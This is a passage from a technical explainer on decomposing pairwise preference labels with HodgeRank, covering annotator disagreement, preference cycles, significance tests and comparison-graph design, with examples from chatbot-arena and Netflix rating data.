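Summed over all pairs, the terms w_ij y_ij² are the energy of the edge flow, which the three Hodge components divide exactly. The full account is therefore

energy of all labels = ranking + local cyclic + global cyclic + within-pair disagreement

In the earlier example of the two emails to the professor, seven of ten annotators preferred the polite one. The ten labels have an energy of 10. The margin is 0.4, so the edge flow accounts for 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. The other 8.4, or 84% of the energy, is within-pair disagreement, even though the pair has a clear majority. The margin accounts for at least half the energy only when more than 85% of annotators agree.

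Averaging the labels for each pair doesn't affect the scores. Jiang and colleagues first define the best ranking as the one closest to all the individual labels, then rewrite the problem in terms of the averages. The two versions differ only by the within-pair term, which doesn't depend on the scores, so the same scores are best in both. But averaging does change how good the fit looks. A ranking share of 90% means that the ranking accounts for 90% of what remains after averaging, which may be a small part of what the annotators expressed.

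The table applies the identity to three items, A, B and C. Annotators compared all three pairs in every case, so there is no global cyclic component.

| Annotators | All labels | Ranking | Local cyclic | Within-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, ranking ABC and CBA, label every pair | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Three, ranking ABC, BCA and CAB, label every pair | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Three, all ranking ABC, label every pair | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
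| Two with opposing numerical scores cover every pair | 30 | 3 | 0 | 27 |
| Three, ranking ABC, BCA and CAB, label one pair each | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

### Disagreement without cycles

Two annotators with the opposite rankings ABC and CBA disagree on every pair. Each margin is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the edge flow is zero and all 6 units of energy are within-pair disagreement. An analyst who sees only the margins can't distinguish these two people, who may both feel strongly, from two who tossed coins and happened to differ on every pair.

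The balance doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators rank the items ABC and 49 rank them CBA. Every margin is 0.02 in favor of the item that comes earlier in the alphabet. The ranking share is 89%, the same as if all 100 agreed, because shrinking every margin by the same factor doesn't change the shares. But the edge flow contains only 0.12 of the 300 units of label energy.

Jiang and colleagues write that when the cyclic residual is small, the ranking should be a "majority consensus". This is correct if it means only that a majority supports the ranking, as 51 people do here. A small residual does not show that annotators mostly agree. Whether they do depends on the size of the margins, which the ranking share does not measure.

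Majority cycles are also a poor test of disagreement, because most mixtures of opinion don't produce one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers every way of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses. Nearly all of these divisions involve some disagreement, but only about 6% produced a majority cycle in a simulation. Cycles are much more likely when there are many responses and annotators rank them at random, and the probability of at least one cycle then approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Real annotators share some preferences, so that result describes an extreme case.

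### Cycles from consistent annotators

The three annotators in Condorcet's paradox rank the items ABC, BCA and CAB. If they all label every pair, the labels are:

| Annotator's ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| BCA | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| CAB | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Margin | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The nine labels have a total energy of 9. Each of the three pairs has three labels and a squared margin of 1/9, so the edge flow has an energy of 3 × 3 × 1/9 = 1. All of this is cyclic because the three margins are equal around the cycle. The remaining 8 units are disagreement within pairs. The cycle therefore contains only a ninth of the energy, even though the annotators' conflict leaves no ranking.

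None of the three is irrational or inconsistent. In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason not to rank AI agents by a single score, and they look for a set of winners instead of one.

A ninth of the label energy is also the most that can be cyclic when consistent annotators all label every pair of three items. Annotators who rank the items ABC, BCA or CAB give labels that sum to +1 around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, as in the rows of the table. Those who rank them CBA, BAC or ACB give labels that sum to −1. The curl of the margins is therefore the share of annotators in the first group minus the share in the second. The cyclic share of the label energy is this difference squared, divided by nine.

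The cyclic component is an odd measure of conflict. One ABC annotator and one ACB annotator disagree about B and C, yet their cyclic component is zero. Three annotators who all rank the items ABC have a cyclic component of 1 unit out of 9, the same as Condorcet's three, because their A-over-C margin isn't the sum of their A-over-B and B-over-C margins. The other 8 units go to the ranking when everyone agrees and to within-pair disagreement in Condorcet's case. The margins also distinguish these two cases, since only Condorcet's annotators produce a majority cycle.

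When consistent annotators label every pair, disagreement between them cannot produce more cyclic energy than perfect agreement does, regardless of the number of items.

### Why averaged scores have no cycles

Now suppose that annotators give scores instead of choosing, and that each label is the difference between two of an annotator's scores. One annotator scores A, B and C at 5, 3 and 1. Another scores them at 2, 3 and 4, which is the opposite order.

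| | A minus B | B minus C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second annotator | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Margin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The margins are the differences between the average scores of 3.5, 3 and 2.5, so the two smaller margins add up exactly to the largest. Margins always add up this way when every annotator labels every pair equally often. The ranking share is 100%, but 27 of the 30 units of label energy are within-pair disagreement.

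Whether a conflict produces cycles depends partly on the form of the question. The cycle among Condorcet's three annotators, for example, disappears if each of them rates the items 3, 2 and 1 in order of preference instead of choosing between pairs.

### Who labels which pair

So far every annotator has labelled every pair. Annotation projects usually divide the work, and this can create cycles or hide them.

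Give each of Condorcet's three annotators just one pair. The ABC annotator compares A with B and prefers A. The BCA annotator compares B with C and prefers B. The CAB annotator compares C with A and prefers C. All three margins are 1, and the data are one pure cycle with 3 units of energy and no within-pair disagreement. There are six ways to hand out the three pairs:

| Annotator who gets A and B | Annotator who gets B and C | Annotator who gets C and A | Preferences in the data |
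|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | BCA | CAB | cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A |
| CAB | ABC | BCA | the same cycle |
| BCA | CAB | ABC | reverse cycle: B over A, C over B, A over C |
| CAB | BCA | ABC | the ranking ABC |
| BCA | ABC | CAB | the ranking BCA |
| ABC | CAB | BCA | the ranking CAB |

The same three people, with the same opinions, can produce either of the two cycles, or any of their own three rankings. In the last three rows, an analyst would find a ranking share of 89% and no sign of conflict.

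A cycle can appear even when the annotators' opinions contain no majority cycle. The two annotators with opposite rankings, ABC and CBA, produced no cyclic energy when they both labelled every pair. But if the ABC annotator labels only A against B and B against C, and the CBA annotator labels only C against A, the result is again a pure cycle, caused entirely by which annotator labelled which pair.

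Random assignment and many labels per pair solve this problem. Each margin then approaches the value it would have if everyone had labelled every pair, which is 1/3 for equal numbers of Condorcet's three types. More labels don't help if the assignment is systematic. If people with one set of preferences always compare A with B, and people with another set always compare B with C, a thousand labels per pair will make a false cycle look well established.

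Average score differences can also form cycles when different people rate different pairs. Jiang and colleagues compared six films using the average difference between ratings that the same Netflix customer gave in the same month. One customer's ratings from a single month cannot form a cycle, so any cycle in the averages must arise because different pairs were averaged over different sets of ratings, as happens when people choose what to watch. If every customer had rated all six films in the same month, there would have been no cycles. Jiang and colleagues report a cyclicity ratio of 0.77 for these averages. The exact figure is doubtful, because the ratio is a share of energy and cannot exceed 1, yet the same table gives 1.15 for another type of margin.

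### Do cycles contain every conflict of interest?

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) extend HodgeRank to individual annotators in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*. They describe the local and global cycles as "collectively decoding all the conflicts of interests in the data". In *From Social to Individuals*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) also write that HodgeRank encodes conflicts between users in its cyclic components, but add that these components don't identify the users.

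Disagreement between annotators does not reliably appear as cycles in averaged margins. The ABC and CBA annotators disagree as much as two people can over three items, but their cyclic components are zero. In Condorcet's case, the cycle accounts for only 1 of the 9 units. A cyclic component can also appear without disagreement, as it does for unanimous annotators and for a single annotator who weighs several criteria, like Tversky's employer.

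Every conflict between annotators does appear in a cycle if each annotator's judgment of each pair is a separate edge, which is how Xu and colleagues define their data. If one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, their two edges point in opposite directions and form a loop. Fitting scores to these individual edges leaves a residual with zero divergence, so it consists entirely of loops. For Condorcet's annotators, all 9 units are in the residual, with 1 in the triangle and 8 in loops between two items.

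But both papers describe local cycles as triangles and global cycles as loops through more than three items, which leaves out the two-item loops where most of the conflict is. The mistake seems to be in the description, not the method. The 2016 paper's model divides the residual of the individual labels into personal deviations, position bias and noise, so it can use disagreements that cancel in the averages. A reader who followed the description and looked for conflict in the cyclic components of averaged margins would miss most of it.

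### What one label per pair leaves open

If each pair has only one label, the within-pair term is always zero because a single number equals its own average, so the zero is not evidence of agreement. Three labels that form a cycle could come from three people with consistent preferences, from one person with cyclic preferences, or from three people clicking at random. The usual record of a comparison doesn't help distinguish these cases, because in the form Zeng and colleagues give, it doesn't identify the annotator.

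Collecting many anonymous labels on the pair fixes the margin, but not what the margin means. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how much remains open. They imagine asking each annotator about the same pair again and again, and define three quantities:

- the margin μ, the average label over all annotators and occasions;
- persistent disagreement τ, the variance between annotators' own long-run average labels;
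- the share α of responses that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.

People without a preference are assumed to toss a fair coin when the form requires a choice. Anonymous forced choices then determine only μ. They are compatible with any τ and α that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For Condorcet's margin of 1/3, persistent disagreement (τ) could be anywhere from 0 to 8/9.

The four populations below all choose A over B 67% of the time, and in all of them two randomly chosen annotators disagree 44% of the time:

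| What the annotators do | τ | α | Chance that an annotator asked twice gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds always prefer A, one third always prefer B | 8/9 | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone prefers A on two thirds of occasions and B on the rest | 0 | 0 | 44% |
| Everyone prefers A on a third of occasions and has no preference on the rest | 0 | 2/3 | 44% |
| One third always prefer A, two thirds never have a preference | 2/9 | 2/3 | 33% |

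The within-pair energy can't separate disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within individual annotators either. With labels of +1 and −1, it is always 1 − μ² per label, where μ is the pair's mean label, so it depends only on the margin, or how evenly the votes are split.

Asking the same annotators again does separate them. Saravanan and colleagues show that

τ = 2 × (rate at which two annotators disagree − rate at which one annotator contradicts themselves)

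For the population with two fixed camps, this gives 2 × (4/9 − 0) = 8/9. The formula also quantifies a gap in the study of research reports, in which any two of three experts disagreed on 29% of comparisons. Persistent disagreement would be 0.18 if each expert would have reversed 20% of their own choices, and 0.58 if they never reversed any. Repeats leave α unknown, but it can be measured directly by letting annotators answer "no preference".

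The formula assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, apart from the annotator's lasting tendencies. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will make disagreement look more persistent than it is. Disagreement can also persist without reflecting real preferences, because someone who misread the instructions will misread them the same way twice. Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that all lasting disagreement reflects values worth preserving. Their experiments use only simulated data, with 512 anonymous labels on each pair plus up to 64 repeat pairs and 64 labels that allow abstention. Few projects could collect that many labels for every pair, so a realistic plan is to collect repeats on a small sample.

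With one label per person, the majority vote can also favor the item with the lower average score. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model describes each annotator separately. For 70% of them A's score is 1 higher than B's, and for the other 30% B's score is 3 higher than A's. The average difference is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, in favor of B. But the logistic curve flattens out, so a lead of 3 gains only about twice as many votes above an even split as a lead of 1. A's expected share of the votes is therefore about 53%, however many people vote.

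In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many repeats per person would fix this. If Δ is the smallest gap between two items' average scores, averaging each person's best-fitting score differences can require a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ². Better methods need only a number proportional to log(1/Δ), and no method can use fewer in the worst case. This logarithmic rate is encouraging, but it assumes that repeated answers are independent and that the steepness of the logistic curve is known. Existing datasets also rarely contain the repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite a January 2024 dataset of 240,000 votes by 90,000 users of LM Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Users in that dataset cast fewer than three votes each on average, and a user's votes may all be on different pairs.

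### Assumptions in place of repeats

The limit Saravanan and colleagues prove applies to each pair taken alone. An analyst can go further by assuming something about how preferences on different pairs are related. If the data record who labelled what, a model of personal deviations can combine one annotator's choices across many pairs. Without annotator identities, the analyst can still assume that the choices come from a few rankings of all the items.

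Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, take the anonymous approach. They asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between items in four tasks. The models' choices were intransitive in ways that a single ranking with independent noise couldn't explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. They also fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, in which each choice follows one of up to five sets of scores. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single set of scores did. A cycle in one model's answers can therefore result from averaging several consistent rankings, as it can in a group of people.

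They also fitted the mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people choose whom a runaway car should sacrifice. One ranking, which mostly favors sparing children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the comparisons. Another, which favors sparing doctors and executives, accounted for 26%, and a third for 15%. A single averaged ranking would have hidden this division. But the choices are pooled across people, so the 26% could come from a distinct group or from a consideration that many people apply some of the time.

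The mixture also doesn't show whether rankings differ because of values or mistakes. When one model was asked which of two American cities has more people, its answers fitted a mixture of several rankings. Denver, the 19th largest city, came 3rd in two of them and 41st in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular cities, which they could recognize because population has a correct answer to check against, while preferences usually don't.

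## How large must the ranking component be to mean anything?

The size of the ranking component depends on which pairs annotators compared as well as on what they preferred. Suppose an annotator ranks four responses ABCD and labels every pair to match, with a margin of 1 for the response she prefers. Only the choice of pairs differs between the rows of this table:

| Pairs she labels | Ranking | Local cyclic | Global cyclic | Average ranking share if she tossed a coin for each pair |
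|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, BC, CD | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| AB, BC, CD, AD | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| AB, BC, CD, AD, AC | 80% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| all six | 83% | 17% | 0% | 50% |

The three pairs in the first row form no loop, so some set of scores will fit whatever labels she gives, and the share is guaranteed to be 100%. The same is true of datasets with two responses per prompt. In the second row, her share equals the average for coin tosses. Her share is above the coin-toss average only in the last two rows, where it is lower than in the first.

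### What coin tosses would give

The last column of the table follows from a short calculation. Suppose m margins all have the same size a and equal weights, and their directions are random. HodgeRank computes each fitted margin as a fixed combination of all the observed ones, Σ_f P_ef y_f, where the numbers P_ef depend only on the comparison graph. Since the ranking component is orthogonal to the rest, its energy is

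Σ_e Σ_f P_ef y_e y_f

When e and f are different edges, the product y_e y_f is positive as often as negative, so it averages to zero. Only the terms with e = f remain, and they add up to a² Σ_e P_ee. The matrix P is a projection, so its diagonal entries sum to the dimension of the space it projects onto. That dimension is n − 1, because there is one score per item and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. The total energy is ma², so for a connected graph

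expected ranking share = (n − 1)/m

On a complete graph, m is n(n − 1)/2, so the expected share is 2/n. For three items, this gives 2/3, which matches the average over the eight ways to label the three pairs. Six of them give a ranking with a share of 8/9, and two give a cycle with a share of zero.

The diagonal entry P_ee is the leverage of edge e, which is 1 if the edge lies on no loop and lower if other comparisons can contradict it. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (Luo and Liu, 2026) shows that when margins or label counts differ, the expected share is the average leverage, weighted by each edge's energy. In the example with five items and six pairs, the leverage is 7/11 for AB and BC, 6/11 for AC and 8/11 for the other three edges. The expected share is 67.5% and the actual share is 61.5%, so the ranking fits slightly worse than it would on average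 with random directions, even though all six comparisons agree with the order ABCDE.

### What a perfect ranking gives

The chance average is a floor for interpreting the share. There is also a ceiling when one annotator labels every pair with +1 or −1, because even a perfect ranking of three or more items then gives a share below 100%. The same is true of a group that agrees completely on one order.

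To find the ceiling, take the item in place k. It beats n − k others and loses to k − 1, so its margins sum to n + 1 − 2k, and its HodgeRank score is (n + 1 − 2k)/n. On a complete graph, the ranking component's energy is n times the sum of the squared scores, which works out at (n² − 1)/3. Dividing by the total energy of n(n − 1)/2 gives

highest possible ranking share = 2(n + 1)/(3n)

With four items the scores are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. The ranking component has 5 of the 6 units of energy, or 83%.

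| Items | Average share from coin tosses | Share of a perfectly consistent annotator | Chance that coin tosses produce a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 89% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 83% | 38% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% | 12% |
| 6 | 33% | 78% | 2% |
| 10 | 20% | 73% | about 1 in 10 million |

The last column is the number of possible rankings, n!, divided by the number of ways to label all the pairs. This is the chance that an annotator who labels each pair once at random produces a perfect ranking. The chance is more than a third with four items and first falls below the usual 5% threshold with six.

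On a complete graph with one label per pair, the ranking component's share carries no more information than a count of cyclic triangles, because, as Luo and Liu note, it falls linearly as that count rises. Four items can form zero, one or two cyclic triangles, which give shares of 83%, 50% and 17%. The ceiling doesn't apply to graded margins, such as average ratings or the vote shares of many annotators, where the ranking component's share can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

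Random errors pull the ranking component's share towards its chance average. Luo and Liu prove that if each label has an independent chance ε of being reversed, the distance between the share and its chance average is multiplied, on average, by (1 − 2ε)². Under the same assumption, this factor equals 2r − 1, where r is the rate at which annotators repeat their own choices. In the study of chatbot memory, participants repeated 68% of their choices, which would correspond to an error rate of 20% and a factor of 0.36. Without errors, a perfect ranking of four responses has a share 33 percentage points above the chance average of 50%. With that error rate, the average share would be 50 + 0.36 × 33 = 62%. This is a rough guide, because real error rates are higher on close pairs, but it suggests that annotators with quite firm preferences can have a share not far above the chance average.

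### The SigRank test

Luo and Liu's test, SigRank, measures how often chance would produce a share as high as the one observed, which can't be determined from the chance average alone. Under its null hypothesis, the pairs compared, the weights and the sizes of the margins are fixed, and the direction of each margin is an independent toss of a fair coin.

The test keeps the graph, the weights and the size of each margin fixed, gives every margin a random sign and recomputes the ranking share. The p-value is the proportion of sign patterns with a ranking share at least as high as the real one. A computer can try every pattern on a small graph, but on a larger one it draws a random sample and counts the real data as one of the draws. The test doesn't assume a logistic curve or any other rule for turning scores into votes.

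Luo and Liu illustrate the test with five items and eight of the ten possible pairs. Each pair is compared twice with the same result, which gives 16 wins and 65,536 possible sign patterns. In their first example, every win agrees with the order ABCDE. The ranking component's share is 0.8625, compared with a chance average of 4/16 = 0.25. Only 28 patterns give a share at least that large, so p is about 0.0004. The second example uses the same pairs, but the wins form several cycles, such as A over E, E over C and C over A. The share is 0.0625 and p is about 0.90. HodgeRank still returns an order, with C first, A last and the other three tied between them.

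Whether a Bradley–Terry model can be fitted does not show how strong the evidence is. The best-fitting scores are infinite in the first example, because no item ever beats one ranked above it, but finite and unique in the second.

The p-value depends heavily on what counts as one coin toss. In the first example, suppose the second win on each pair came from the same annotator repeating a remembered answer. There would then be eight independent results instead of 16. The share would still be 0.8625 and the same 28 patterns would reach it, but there would be only 256 possible patterns, so p would be 0.11. Luo and Liu require analysts to choose the unit before testing, and analysts can't tell from the margins whether they chose correctly.

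The same share can also be meaningless in a small dataset and significant in a larger one. Luo and Liu take a reference item O and add pairs of items below it, so that O beats A₁ and B₁, A₁ beats B₁, and likewise for each new pair. Each triangle has a share of 8/9, which is not significant because coin tosses reach it three times in four. With K triangles the overall share is still 8/9, but coin tosses reach it only if none of the K triangles is a cycle, which has probability (3/4)^K. For 11 triangles this probability is 0.042, so the overall share is significant.

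### SigRank and Bradley–Terry on real votes

Luo and Liu applied the test to 22,998 votes on 20 models from Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena). They treated the margin between two models in one language as a single unit, weighted by its number of votes, and fitted one set of scores to all languages. Alongside SigRank, they ran a Bradley–Terry test of whether all models in a group have equal scores. The Bradley–Terry test treats every vote as independent.

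| | LLaMA group | Pythia group |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 | 2 |
| Votes | 2,684 | 164 |
| Nonzero margins | 162 | 7 |
| Ranking share | 79.8% | 75.8% |
| Chance average | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| SigRank p-value | 0.000005 | 0.27 |
| Bradley–Terry test | rejects equal scores | rejects equal scores |

For LLaMA, none of 199,999 random sign patterns matched the observed share. Giving every language the same total weight lowered the share to 49%, but the test still detected a ranking.

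The two groups have similar ranking shares, but the evidence for Pythia is much weaker. Its two models, oasst-pythia-12b and dolly-v2-12b, met in nine languages, and the first won 109 of 164 votes. By the Bradley–Terry test, a lead that large would arise by chance about once in 40,000 times. But with only two models, the decomposition can detect inconsistency only between languages, and voters in some languages favored the second model. Chance alone would produce an average ranking share of 68%, because a few languages with many votes account for most of the energy. With equal weight for each language, Pythia's ranking share drops to 7%.

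Both results can be right. The pooled voters preferred the first model, but the data don't establish that this preference holds across languages. Someone who wants to serve the same mix of users might reasonably rely on the pooled preference, but a claim that one model is generally better would need evidence that the preference holds across languages.

The tests also respond differently when votes on the same pair are correlated, which could happen if one person votes repeatedly. In simulations with 18 equally good items, 54 pairs and nine votes on each pair, both tests gave false positives about 5% of the time when votes were independent. With a correlation of 0.10, the false positive rate rose to 59% for the Bradley–Terry test but stayed at about 5% for SigRank. However, SigRank has lower power. In a setting with independent votes and modest differences between items, it detected the differences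 in 52% of simulations, compared with 70% for Bradley–Terry.

If SigRank doesn't reject its null hypothesis, there may still be a ranking. The Claude group in the same data had only five nonzero margins, and the smallest p-value that five signs can produce is 1/16, or 0.0625, so even a perfect result could not have passed at the 5% level. Rejecting the null shows only that some ranking component exists, not that the order is secure. SigRank detected a ranking in the English votes, but deleting 139 of the 20,670 judgments, or 0.7%, changed the Bradley–Terry winner from gpt-4 to claude-instant-v1.

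### Testing for misfit instead

Lack-of-fit tests start from the opposite null hypothesis, that score differences plus noise explain the margins, and reject it when the cyclic components are too large for noise. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), Singh and Davidov developed such tests for both dense and sparse comparison graphs, and they report that several real datasets contained "substantial and previously unrecognized intransitivity". In an earlier paper, *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024), they also test models that lie between a pure ranking and no structure. These models allow a few chosen cycles, and the test checks whether the squared residual is still too large.

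A lack-of-fit test needs to know how noisy the margins are, which usually means several labels on each pair. SigRank can work with one.

The five-item example shows how the tests can disagree without contradicting each other. Suppose each of its six pairs has 20 independent labels, so that a margin of 0.6 means 16 votes to 4. Multiplying the energies by 20 gives 19.2 for the ranking component and 12 for the two cyclic components together. If every vote were a fair coin toss, these would average 4 and 2, the numbers of free dimensions. Standard chi-squared approximations then give:

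| Question | Observed | Expected under the null hypothesis | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do voters favor some items over others? (equal-score test) | ranking energy 19.2 | 4 | 0.0007 |
| Do the six directions fit a ranking better than coin tosses? (SigRank on the margins) | share 61.5% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| Do the margins differ from score differences by more than noise? (lack of fit) | cyclic energy 12 | at most 2 | below 0.003 |

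The voters clearly favor some items, but one score per item clearly doesn't fit the sizes of their margins. SigRank finds nothing because six directions are too few. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, 42 contain no preference cycle, and all 42 have a share of at least 61.5%.

In this example the lack-of-fit test rejects the model even though no preference cycle exists, because the test detects inconsistent margins whatever their source. With enough labels it will reject the model on almost any dataset, since no simple model describes people exactly. The test is most useful for checking whether a cyclic component could be noise. The cyclicity ratio then gives the component's size.

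### When global cycles are possible

The same calculation gives the chance average for the cyclic components. With equal margins and weights, random directions give each component, on average, a share equal to its number of free dimensions divided by m. For the global component, that number is the graph's first Betti number, which is the number of independent holes. A hole is a loop of compared pairs that no set of triangles fills in. In the five-item example, the six edges give six dimensions, of which four belong to the ranking, one to the triangle ABC, and one to the loop through A, C, D and E.

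If the first Betti number is zero, the global component is zero whatever the annotators prefer. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in this case, margins that sum to zero around every triangle also sum to zero around every loop. They also point out that this doesn't hold for the directions of preference alone. Suppose annotators prefer a reference answer to each of four others, and prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If nobody compared A with C or B with D, every triangle includes the reference answer, so none is cyclic. The graph also has no holes, yet A, B, C and D form a preference cycle.

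How many pairs does it take to close the holes? Suppose each pair of n items has the same probability p of being compared. Kahle (2007), in *Topology of random clique complexes*, proved that for large n, such a graph almost always has holes when p lies between 1/n and 1/√n. Below 1/n it has almost no loops to begin with, and above n^(−1/3) triangles fill every loop. Kahle (2012), in *Sharp vanishing thresholds for cohomology of random flag complexes*, settled what happens in between by showing that the holes last until

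p = √(1.5 log n / n)

and then vanish. This adds a slowly growing factor of √(log n) to the n^(3/2) pairs that Xu and colleagues report. *Maximal persistence in random clique complexes* (2022) summarizes the two thresholds in the same way, leaving out the logarithm.

Jiang and colleagues cite Kahle's work but misstate the range of p where holes occur as 1/n² to 1/n, in both the preprint and the published article. A graph that sparse is in many separate pieces and hardly ever contains a loop, which a hole requires. A random graph isn't connected until p reaches about log n / n, so anyone who relied on the printed range would conclude that a connected graph almost never has global cycles, when many do.

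For 100 items, the formulas give about 230 randomly chosen pairs for the comparison graph to become connected and about 1,300 for the holes to disappear. These are limits for large n, but the reason for the second figure applies at any size. The last holes tend to come from a compared pair that belongs to no triangle because no third item has been compared with both of its members. With 1,300 pairs compared, about one such pair remains on average.

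Between those two densities, much of any random error falls in the global component. A graph of 460 random pairs among 100 items has about 130 triangles, so at least 460 − 99 − 130 = 231 dimensions belong to the global component. If annotators clicked at random, the ranking would get about 22% of the energy on average, and the global component at least 50%. With 1,300 pairs, the ranking would get 8% and local cycles would get nearly all of the rest. Kahle (2007) shows that the effect gets stronger in larger graphs, where holes can account for almost all the dimensions. Noise alone can therefore produce a large global component in sparse data, so a large one isn't by itself a sign that people's preferences run in long cycles.

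### Choosing which pairs to compare

The pairs should be chosen carefully because the comparison graph affects both the ranking and its certificate of reliability. *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs* (Osting, Xiong and colleagues, 2015) compares three methods: random sampling with repeats allowed, random sampling without repeats, and a greedy method that picks each new pair to strengthen the graph's weakest connection.

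A comparison graph can be judged by its Fiedler value, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. The error in the scores is at most the noise in the items' vote totals divided by this value. For 16 items with equal weights, a complete graph has a Fiedler value of 16, while a chain in which each item is compared only with its neighbors has a value of 0.04. Both graphs are connected and give a ranking, but the same amount of noise can move the scores about 400 times as far in the chain.

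The eigenvector for the Fiedler value assigns each item a number, and poorly connected groups of items get very different numbers, so the greedy method adds the pair with the largest difference. Random sampling is simpler and lets many annotators work at once without coordination. Avoiding repeated pairs helps once the graph starts to fill up. For 60 draws among 16 items, the approximate formulas of Osting and colleagues give a Fiedler value of 3.3 without repeats and 1.8 with them.

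Simulations with 16 items showed the same pattern. The greedy method produced the most accurate scores when there were few comparisons, and random sampling without repeats caught up as the graph became dense. Reversing 10% or 30% of the labels narrowed the gaps between methods. Osting and colleagues found that the methods ranked the same way on 38,400 comparisons of video quality and 43,266 of image quality, although there they used the scores from all the data as the true scores. For small sets of items, they recommend the greedy method for roughly the first half of the pairs, then random sampling without repeats. For very large sets, they recommend random sampling with repeats, because the differences between the methods shrink and it needs the least computation.

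This advice aims at accurate scores and can conflict with other goals. Never repeating a pair gives a better-connected graph, but it leaves no way to measure within-pair disagreement and no direct estimate of the noise for a lack-of-fit test. If the purpose is to learn how far annotators agree, some of the budget should go to repeat judgments of the same pair.

*HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* also proposes a method that uses the labels already collected. Before each new comparison, the method estimates how much a label on each possible pair would change what is known about the scores, then selects the pair with the largest expected change. In simulations with 16 items and about a third of the labels wrong, both this method and the greedy one recovered the true order better than random sampling and shortened the stage of data collection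 during which the graph had holes. On the video and image data, the label-based method did slightly better than the greedy one, but it is more sensitive to early mistakes because a wrong label affects which pairs are chosen next.

The label-based method makes the result harder to test. SigRank treats the graph as fixed, so its guarantee doesn't cover data in which earlier answers determined later questions. The greedy method avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels. The label-based method also selects close pairs more often, which is efficient for ranking but gives more weight to the comparisons people find hardest, so a ranking share from such data is not comparable with one from randomly chosen pairs.

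### A high share with an uncertain order

The Netflix data show that a ranking share close to 100% doesn't make every position in the ranking reliable. Jiang and colleagues chose six films rated in each of 74 months. Because average ratings had drifted up for some films and down for others, they compared only ratings by the same customer in the same month. They computed margins from these ratings in three ways, and their preprint gives cyclicity ratios of 0.77, 1.15 and 0.30.

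The impossible value of 1.15 comes from a missing percent sign. The version that Jiang, Lim and colleagues published in 2011 labels the row as percentages:

| Margin | Cyclicity ratio | Ranking share | Order of the top three films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating difference | 0.77% | 99.23% | Shakespeare in Love, Witness, October Sky |
| Mean log ratio of ratings | 1.15% | 98.85% | Witness, Shakespeare in Love, October Sky |
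| Difference in vote share | 0.30% | 99.70% | Shakespeare in Love, October Sky, Witness |

Customers rated every pair, so the graph is complete and all the cycles are local. With equal weights and margins of equal size, random directions would give an average ranking share of 33%. The actual shares are far higher, but they don't show that customers agreed, because averaging can hide differences in taste.

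All three versions put Interview with the Vampire fourth, Dune fifth and The Waterboy last, but no two agree on the top three. To find the doubtful positions, Jiang and colleagues used the relative curl, which compares the inconsistency around a triangle with the score difference on one of its edges:

relative curl = (y_ij + y_jk + y_ki) / (3(θ_i − θ_j))

A value above 1 or below −1 means that the average cyclic flow around the triangle is larger than the gap between the two items' scores, so their order is in doubt. Only two values were that large, 3.6 and 4.1, and both were for Witness and October Sky, which are 0.004 apart in the first ranking. A cyclic component with less than 1% of the energy is small compared with the gap between the best and worst films, but it can be several times the gap between two films ranked next to each other.

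Jiang and colleagues call the vote-share ranking the best of the three because it has the lowest cyclicity ratio. But when they compared the rankings with scores from a website that collects film reviews, it was not the closest match. It orders three of the 15 pairs differently from the reviewers, while the ranking from mean rating differences, with more than twice the cyclicity ratio, differs on only two. Six films are too few to show which method is better in general.

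## How are one annotator's deviations estimated alongside the consensus?

When a dataset records who gave each label, an analyst can fit the individual labels, using one set of scores for the group and a correction for each annotator. Averaging the labels into margins first would discard the information about who preferred what.

### The mixed-effects model

In their 2016 paper, Xu and colleagues extended HodgeRank in this way. If annotator u sees item i on the left of the screen and item j on the right, the model for the label is

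y^u_ij = (θ_i + δ^u_i) − (θ_j + δ^u_j) + γ^u + ε^u_ij

- θ_i is the common score of item i, the same for everyone.
- δ^u_i is the personal deviation, or how much higher annotator u scores item i than the common score. The sum θ_i + δ^u_i is the annotator's own score for the item.
- γ^u is the position bias. It is positive for an annotator who tends to choose the left-hand item whatever it is.
- ε^u_ij is random noise that averages zero.

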